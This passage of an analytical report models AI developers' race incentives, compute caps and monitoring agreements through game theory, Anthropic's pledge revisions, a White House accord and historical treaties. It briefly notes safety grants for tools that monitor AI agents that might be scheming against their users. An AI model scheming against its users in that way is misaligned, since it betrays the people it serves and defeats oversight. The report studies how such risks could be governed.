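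Joint research is legally safer. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires US courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture before ruling it illegal, and it lets companies that notify the government limit the damages they might owe. The act generally doesn't protect terms that restrict what members research outside the venture. Two developers could therefore probably run a safety fund together, but adding a cap on training would be much riskier.

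This makes unequal contributions attractive. In the two-to-one arrangement for safety research, the patient developer compensates the impatient one by doing more of the work, and neither pays the other or limits its products. Developers can't safely use the same method to secure a compute cap. If the patient developer paid extra into the fund on the condition that its rival trained smaller models, the restriction would be part of the bargain whether or not the rival received cash. Developers that want both a cap and payments would probably need a law that exempts the agreement, or a government that sets the cap and makes the payments itself.

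### Existing safety funds

AI companies have pooled money for safety research, but not enough to compensate anyone for slowing down. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum, and from four philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in $10 million in a little over two hours.

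The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, in December 2025, it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects include tools to monitor AI agents that might be scheming against their users, and tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

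The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers, so it can't be used to compensate a member for restraint. Its management has also become less independent. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the Meridian Institute as the fund's independent administrator, but Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then. That may not matter much for awarding research grants, but an escrow account would need an agent independent of the companies whose money it held.

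The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a larger pool, which awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries in March 2026, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Competing developers are evidently willing to pay into the same fund, but their contributions are so small compared with their revenue that even a very impatient company could afford them.

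## Compute limits when being ahead pays

Neither developer in the running example cares about being ahead. In a real race a lead is worth money, so each developer also has to worry that its rival will secretly exceed the cap to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh include the temptation to pull ahead in their model of two firms that race or pause around a moving safety threshold.

### Profits, speed and danger

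Each firm's capability, A, grows at the speed the firm chooses, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The threshold rises at speed g, which is less than 1. Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0

If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's profit grows at α and its rival's shrinks at β. The shared risk of disaster depends on D, the distance of the more capable firm above the threshold. The risk is zero until D is positive, then stays level or rises as D grows. Development costs nothing in the model, so the only benefit of slowing down is a lower risk of disaster.

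Two firms that start level at the threshold can both advance at speed g and never face any danger. For each unit of current profit, this permanent pacing is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

where r is the discount rate. If both firms race forever instead, their profits grow faster, but a disaster may end them. Racing is worth

R = ∫ e^(−(r − α + β)t − Λ(t)) dt, over all future dates t

where e^(−Λ(t)) is the chance that no disaster has happened by date t.

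In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, and each unit of distance above the threshold adds about 6.4 to the hazard rate. P is then 0.40 and R is about 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing to racing.

### When racing and pacing are equilibria

The danger grows during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The effective hazard is 0.9 in the example.

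They compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs. A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed g loses (1 − g)α in profit growth if it slows alone. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β).

| Effective hazard | Range in the example | Feedback equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and none with permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
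| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In the example, suppose a firm with a small lead slows at the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. An agreement could help these firms just by changing what each expects the other to do. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

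Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but it never removes the racing equilibrium, even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm. If the firms are already far above the threshold, they race on even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. After a long race, firms could therefore reject a proposal to slow down that they would have accepted earlier.

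### A condition for permanent pacing

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to the whole history of the game. Suppose the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, however far the firms get ahead of safety. Permanent pacing from the threshold is then sustainable if and only if each firm prefers it to mutual racing at every point along the way. With the profit function above, this condition is P ≥ R.

The condition is necessary because a firm can always start to race from the threshold. Since its rival can't go any faster, the danger is the same as in a mutual race, and the rival is no more capable than it would be in one. The firm therefore gets at least R by racing, so it won't pace for less. This part of the argument holds without a limit on the hazard.

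The condition is sufficient because both firms can threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing. Given the limit on the hazard, racing is the best reply to racing, so each firm would carry out the threat. But as with other permanent punishments, both firms might later want to call off the race. The pacing equilibrium needs a much milder response, in which a firm that gets slightly ahead pauses while its rival catches up. This resembles the penance in the compute-cap game.

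### One patient firm and one impatient firm

A lower shared discount rate favors pacing because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race. The model has only one rate, but its necessary condition compares only a firm's own payoffs, so we can apply it to each firm at that firm's own rate, requiring P₁ ≥ R₁ for one and P₂ ≥ R₂ for the other. The two-rate results below are this report's own calculations, not published results.

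Suppose the hazard is κD, proportional to the distance above the threshold, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 as before. The patient firm discounts at 1.5 and the impatient one at 3.

| Firm | Slope κ from which permanent pacing is at least as good as mutual racing | Slope κ above which a leader would slow even if its rival kept racing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.33 | 4.26 |
| Impatient | 2.90 | 7.45 |

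Permanent pacing requires both firms to prefer it to racing, so the slope must be at least 2.90. Between 1.33 and 2.90, only the patient firm prefers pacing. At a slope of 2, for example, the patient firm gets 1.00 from pacing and 0.88 from racing, while the impatient firm gets 0.40 from pacing and 0.42 from racing, so the impatient firm would start a race.

The two firms disagree because a race is profitable early and dangerous later. At a slope of 2, after allowing for the chance of disaster, a firm's expected profit is higher under racing than under pacing for the first unit of time and lower after that. The patient firm gives profit at the end of that first unit a weight of 0.22, while the impatient firm gives it 0.05.

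If the hazard instead jumps to a constant level λ as soon as the firms cross the threshold, discount rates make no difference. Racing is then worth

R = 1/(r − α + β + λ)

and comparing this with P gives λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), from which r has dropped out. Expected profit grows at one steady rate under racing and another under pacing, so whichever rate is higher gives more at every later date. There is nothing for a patient and an impatient firm to disagree about. Unequal patience is therefore a threat to pacing if danger builds up gradually as models outrun their safeguards, but not if most of it appears at once.

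A patient firm makes a permanent race less likely, though it doesn't make permanent pacing any easier for its impatient rival to accept. Two impatient firms could remain in a racing equilibrium at any slope up to 7.45. If one of them is patient, that equilibrium disappears above 4.26, because the patient firm would sometimes slow down whatever its rival did.

The slopes of 1.33 and 2.90 are only necessary conditions when the hazard rises without limit. If the hazard levels off at 1, which equals (1 − g)α here, the required slopes rise to about 1.48 and 3.38. The permanent threat then also works with two discount rates, because a firm whose rival is racing can expect at least as much profit at every date from racing as from any slower path.

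The discount rates of 1.5 and 3 are per unit of model time, not per year. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The discount rate has to exceed α − β, or the value of a race without disasters would be infinite. If a unit of time lasted ten years, the rates would be 15% and 30% a year, but two racing firms' profits would grow by only about 10% a year. The example shows which firm blocks a deal, but not how dangerous AI has to be before real companies would agree to one.

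Two firms can also sometimes both do better by taking turns to race than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium of this kind with a constant hazard. The equilibrium requires r + λ < α, so it works only for firms that are patient enough, and the firms again share a discount rate. If their discount rates differed, the less patient firm would presumably want the first turn, and its partner would have to trust it to wait afterwards.

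### Progress that rivals can't see

So far each firm has been able to see its rival's capability at every moment. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals observe a capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to affect profits and danger. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

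The effect of the lag depends on the danger. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough for pacing. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag. In between, provided that the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, there is a longest tolerable lag, L*, at which secretly racing is worth exactly as much as pacing:

∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds = P

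The first integral is the cheating firm's profit while its rival is still pacing. The second is its profit after the rival starts to race, and the factor in front of the second integral is the lasting benefit of the lead.

With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the same values of α, β and g, L* is 0.63 for the patient firm and 0.27 for the impatient one (calculated here). Because the hazard is constant, the two firms agree that pacing beats an open race. They respond differently to the chance of cheating in secret because the benefit of an undetected head start comes before the cost of the race that follows. An agreement between them fails if the lag exceeds 0.27, even though the patient firm would comply with a lag of up to 0.63.

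Firms can shorten the lag by letting outsiders see their internal progress. The paper suggests embedding evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, to track a company's models before release. If rivals learned about secret progress immediately, they could respond before the company profited from it.

### A shrinking response window

A monitoring system that is fast enough when an agreement is signed may later become too slow. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with a 36-month pause in which the leading and following countries stop capability research but their compute still doubles every six months.

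The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed research on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, twice its lag, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. After a year of pausing, the larger stock of chips cuts the catch-up time to 8.6 months, and after two years to 5.7. The leader's response window, w, is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

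Suppose inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they do so within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that cheats without being caught in time gets T, one that is caught ends up in an open race worth 𝑅, and one that complies gets C. Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − 𝑅)/(C − 𝑅)]

Monitoring costs each country ηm, paid in advance, so neither will agree to it unless

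m ≤ (C − 𝑅)/η

An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions for both countries. In Gan's example, C is 2.5, T is 3.2, 𝑅 is 1 and η is 27, so ξ is 0.383 and the countries will accept monitoring at a rate of at most 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence requires a rate of 0.032 at the start, 0.054 at month 18 and 0.067 at month 24. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.9 months long, so month 18.9 is the last workable date.

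At the start, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Changing one term at a time moves the last date on which the countries would still cooperate.

| Change to the agreement | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
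| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more rewarding. Gan cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises C to 2.6. With cheaper monitoring, the model applies only up to month 31.8, because after that the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Month 31.8 is therefore not a date of collapse.

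Countries that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries in the example would refuse to pay for that much monitoring even on the first day, although they would agree at half the price.

The dates are sensitive to the payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. With the risks from the scenario his model is based on, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can sustain cooperation. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

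### What renegotiation and impatience would change

Gan acknowledges that his game doesn't solve renegotiation or repeated renewals. It treats each review date separately and holds the value of cooperating fixed at 2.5. But if both countries knew at month 12 that they would refuse to pay for monitoring at month 24, they would expect less than 2.5 from continuing, and the agreement could fail sooner. However, they could also use the month 12 review to agree on better terms, such as an earlier restart or a detection standard that tightens as the window shrinks. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

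Discounting would make deterrence more expensive, because a cheat cares less about a finding that comes late. Unequal discounting would also affect who is willing to pay. The countries pay for monitoring at the start, while much of the benefit comes at the end. Suppose the whole gain of 1.5 from cooperating arrives after 36 months. Discounted to the day of signing, it is worth 1.29 to a country with a rate of 5% a year and 0.71 to a country with a rate of 25%. Deterrence at the start costs each of them 0.86. The patient country would sign and the impatient one would refuse. (These figures are calculated here from Gan's payoffs.)

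The patient country has a surplus of 0.43, so it could rescue this deal by covering the impatient country's shortfall of 0.15. Paying that amount directly to the inspectors would prevent the impatient country from taking a lump sum and then walking away. The subsidy would only get the agreement started, though, and the window would keep shrinking.

### What a cap has to cover

The response window shrinks in Gan's model because the pause limits research but not chips. If the agreement also froze each country's stock of chips, a secret programme launched in the second year would have no more compute than one launched on the first day, and the window would stay about the same. A chip freeze would burden companies more than a pause on research alone, since they also need chips to serve customers, but it would remove the main reason for the agreement to expire.

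Verifying either kind of limit requires counting the chips and knowing something about what they are doing. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as his example, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would happen only in audited clusters, and research would be open to view.

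Inspectors would have to find quite small undeclared sites. In Gan's calibration, the follower can catch up in a year by combining what it absorbs from the leader with its own research, which is equivalent to about 1.7% of the leader's compute. Finding the sites is also only part of the task. A US assessment of the START nuclear arms treaty, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and taking countermeasures in time as separate tasks.

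A cap on research compute also has to be strict to slow progress much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research, this period lasts 18 months. Halving that share to 25% extends it only to 22.1 months, because quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress and the stock of chips keeps growing. A 12-month delay requires cutting the share to 7.7%.

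The form of the cap matters most when a serious rival stays outside the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan) compares several rules for a leader whose follower keeps racing. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, and 41% if the leader limits capability research to 5% of its compute throughout and devotes 25% to safety. Under a ceiling on monthly risk, however, the chance rises to 97%, because the ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and lets the less careful follower catch up. A cap that tightens as measured risk rises could therefore increase the danger unless it also binds the follower.

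### How much of the hurry is impatience

The paper on prizes offers a way to compare impatience with the desire to win. Three labs each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab accepted it. For a racing lab in the calibration, the figure is 8.3 percentage points, made up as follows:

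- 0.25 points come from discounting at 3% a year.
- 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

If one rule bound all three labs, only the 0.25 points would remain. The labs would cut research to 0.06% of compute, the takeoff period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

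These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan assumes that labs put half of their compute into research and fits the strength of the contest to produce that result, which partly builds in a large role for the prize. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule. If labs already count all of the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only 39%.

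Gan assumes that the labs share a discount rate. If one lab discounted at 5% a year and another at 25%, and both started with equal research shares, their thresholds for accepting a month's delay would be as follows (calculated for this report).

| Situation | Patient lab | Impatient lab |
|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 8.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Choosing one rule for everyone | 0.42 points | 2.08 points |

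While the labs race, competition dominates both labs' decisions, so the impatient lab's threshold is only about 1.6 times the patient lab's. When they discuss a common rule, the impatient lab's threshold is five times the patient lab's. The patient lab would set the limit on research somewhere between 0.06% and 0.33% of compute, and the impatient lab between 0.33% and 3.1%. Two labs that behave similarly in a race could therefore disagree a lot about a common rule.

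### Whether firms can respond to each other

Unlike Gan's labs, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace without outside enforcement. Gan's labs choose their research shares only once, so none can punish a rival for speeding up, and a lab that had pledged to follow the common rule would gain by breaking it. One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Its rivals may slow down a little or even speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

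In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wiola Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also study firms that make once-and-for-all decisions. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they show how the incentive to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Gan reports that they also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, each new lab brings its own compute, and all labs devote the same share of it to research. If total hazard depends only on that share, the share is 11% with two labs, 50% with three and 95% with four. If each new lab also adds its own hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total hazard still rises in his calibrated cases.

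*Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms observe and respond to each other's progress but makes stopping irreversible. It focuses on how quickly firms can monitor each other and whether each believes its rival is rational. A firm that has stopped can't threaten to start again, so it can't use the punishment that sustains permanent pacing in their later model. For compute limits, this is a reason to prefer a pause that developers can reverse quickly over one that requires them to dismantle their data centres.

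Publishing all capability research immediately would remove the contest without any threats, because no lab could get ahead. Gan finds that labs with the same discount rate would then slow to the pace of the common rule. If their discount rates differed, the least patient lab would set the pace, because it would keep adding research after the others had stopped (an extension calculated for this report). In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and it would help foreign rivals catch up.

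## Evidence from AI commitments, treaties and experiments

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the old promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's responses. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or, for a security problem, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the company's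 security met the required standard.

Only a footnote made these requirements depend on competitors. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Competitors are central to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains three commitments about them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far. The two commitments that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

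| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
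| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles the leader's behavior in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. But in the equilibrium, a rival that has caught up also slows at the safety threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the duty to delay ends if a careless rival catches up, so the policy requires no delay in a close race with such a rival, which is when pausing alone would hurt Anthropic the most.

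The second commitment is also easy to escape, because it applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor meets the standard. If five competitors each independently had an 80% chance of meeting it, all five would do so only 33% of the time. A single secretive company could release Anthropic from the commitment even if that company was being careful.

Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that if the promise had always depended on what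 others did, Anthropic could have written that into the policy directly. The footnote in version 2.2 partly addresses this objection, but it only let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a specific danger from a rival. The new policy requires a delay only if certain conditions hold, so the commenter is right that the change is large.

Anthropic later found its pledge unattractive, but this is poor evidence about patience. The company explains the change by what its competitors might do, and neither version of its policy shows how it weighs the future. The pledge also wasn't part of a bargain in which rivals had slowed down in return, so none could respond to its withdrawal by speeding up again. Anthropic mainly risked criticism and the loss of trust among people who had relied on the pledge.

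### Who can change the policy and who would notice

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.0, the company can publish a change on the day it takes effect, so competitors may get no warning.

Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and May 2026. The ninth, version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), followed in July and still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Some revisions loosened the policy, such as one in May 2025 that excluded more kinds of insider threat from one of its security standards. Others tightened it, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk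 reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months. After it once finished three days late, an early revision of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the delay had posed minimal risk and that a longer interval would prevent rushed tests, which is plausible. But Anthropic only had to persuade its own board to accept the change, whereas a party to an agreement would have had to persuade its partners, who could have asked for something in return.

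Outsiders can easily see changes to the policy because Anthropic publishes a list of them, but they would find it harder to detect a breach of the terms in force. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Version 3.0 of the policy adds risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. These experts must keep trade secrets confidential but can otherwise publish whatever they like, including criticism of Anthropic.

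### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, whether or not its rivals did the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. The pledges give outsiders information about AI development without slowing it down.

A company that sent the evaluators away would lose very little directly, since it would keep its chips, models and customers. But the evaluators would know immediately, and if they could tell anyone, rivals would learn of it before the company gained much from whatever it wanted to hide. The arrangement's value therefore depends on whether the evaluators are free to speak. If they could report only to their host, a competitor would learn nothing from their presence and might not hear of their removal.

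Altman's promise, unlike Amodei's, also depends on what the other company does. Read literally, a promise to match lets OpenAI restrict its evaluators' access as soon as Anthropic restricts access for its own. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep its evaluators' access generous, because it might learn less about OpenAI if it cut that access. It also means that one company could weaken both commitments without either company breaking a promise.

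### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document that companies joined voluntarily. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

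- Technical controls monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator tests the controls independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

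The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so leaving it would break no law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that left would probably worry most about annoying a government that can restrict its exports.

A company that stayed in the accord but neglected its duties might go unnoticed for a long time. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits even if one audit was much stricter.

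The accord's terms are easy to reopen, since the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord also allows that its measures may later become law. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signers committed to the controls whether or not that happens.

A meeting between the companies and the government on 3 December produced the first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December 2026, CNA reports. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so auditors may start work before the standards are agreed. The board committees "will aim" to hold their first compliance reviews by then too. A government task force is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of 4 October (about 1 February), and its report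 could lead to new terms.

All four layers concern how carefully a company checks its models, and none limits how fast it develops them. Complying is therefore a small burden compared with a cap on compute. A developer that discounts the future at 25% a year could sign as readily as one that discounts it at 5%, so the accord's survival would be weak evidence that two such developers could keep to a real slowdown.

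### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have had to write agreements for parties that lose very different amounts by waiting. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, much as the stock of risk persists in the running example. Developing countries had used few CFCs and expected to need more as they grew richer, so an immediate freeze would have been a heavy burden on them.

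Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals per person ten extra years to comply. In 1990, the parties added a fund through which richer countries would cover the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Industrialized countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1996, with a few exemptions, and developing countries by 2010.

This timetable looks like the precommitment plan in the running example, in which the impatient developer has no reason to make its later cuts once it has received its early reward. The protocol avoids this problem by paying for cuts around the time they fall due. Donors usually refill the fund every three years, and from the late 1990s many countries received their money in stages as they showed that their consumption had fallen. A developing country that can't meet its obligations because the money hasn't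 arrived can formally notify the other parties.

A country can leave the Montreal Protocol on one year's notice after four years of membership. It would lose access to the protocol's fund, and the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it in the controlled chemicals. The parties can speed up the phase-out of an already controlled chemical with a two-thirds vote, which binds everyone. Since the 1990 amendment, that vote has also needed a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can change the timetable without majority support from the other.

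Countries report their own production and consumption of CFCs, but atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. AI developers have no such check on each other, because atmospheric measurements can't reveal a secret training run.

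The Montreal Protocol's record doesn't show that payments and later deadlines can keep parties with different discount rates in an agreement. Waiting was costly for developing countries because they were poor and had used few CFCs, not necessarily because they were impatient. Chemical companies also found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, which made compliance much cheaper than many had feared. AI developers may never find such a cheap substitute for computing power.

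### The Washington naval treaty

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit their total tonnage. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it couldn't afford a building race against the United States, which had far more industry.

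The Washington Naval Treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and a country that wanted to end it had to give two years' notice. Notice from one country would end the treaty for all five and require them to hold a conference within a year. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and walked out of further talks in January 1936. The treaty's limits lapsed at the end of that year.

A notice period removes much of the reward for leaving first. In the compute-cap game, a developer that races while its rival complies gets 5 per period, but if the rival has enough warning to start racing at the same time, each gets only 1. Anthropic's policy doesn't include a notice period to protect its competitors. But notice doesn't stop a party from preparing before an agreement ends. Japanese designers began work in 1934 on the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, and the first was under construction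 within a year of the Washington Naval Treaty's expiry.

The treaty also relied on countries to report the size of their own ships, without inspectors, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons. It restricted the size of cruisers but not their number, so countries competed by building cruisers until a second treaty limited them in 1930.

Japan left the treaty after it had become less attractive relative to the alternative. By 1934, Japan had built nearly all the ships it was allowed, while the United States was well below its limits and had just authorized construction to reach them. Continuing the treaty would therefore have let the United States widen its lead. Japanese naval leaders who opposed the limits had also gained influence at the expense of those who had negotiated them, and these opponents demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States.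 These reasons concern relative power and status, and don't show that Japan had become less patient.

The treaty lasted for 14 years even though its members knew the earliest date it could end. Reasoning backwards from that date suggests it should have collapsed sooner. The countries may have expected to renew it, and a battleship takes years to build, so no country could gain much from a sudden breach. An AI developer, by contrast, might gain an advantage from a breach within months.

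### An AI race in the laboratory

Treaties differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of patience, but an experiment can change one thing at a time. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) reported the closest experiment to an AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the study, and paired them as competing companies.

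In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player one step forward and Unsafe moves them one and a half. Each player gets 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 points, and if they tie, they split it. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

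The experiment varied only the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. The expected points per player in a nine-round game, calculated for this report, make the incentives clearer.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

Racing in every round is therefore very bad for both players when the maximum risk is 90%. But a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds, against someone who never does, wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, so even cautious players have a reason to try to get slightly ahead.

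Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behavior. The 10% condition, which the researchers added later, differed from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more Unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the regressions and discussion suggest fewer.

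In later exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous move. This fits the idea that developers speed up in response to each other, but it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the next.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the regression. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the coefficients indicate the reverse, with slightly more Unsafe choices by those who were ahead.

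None of this tests unequal patience. Every player faced the same 20% chance of the game ending, which works like a common discount factor of 0.8 per round. Risk aversion is also different from impatience. Finally, the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas developers have a reason to negotiate because the harm is shared.

### Language models in the same race

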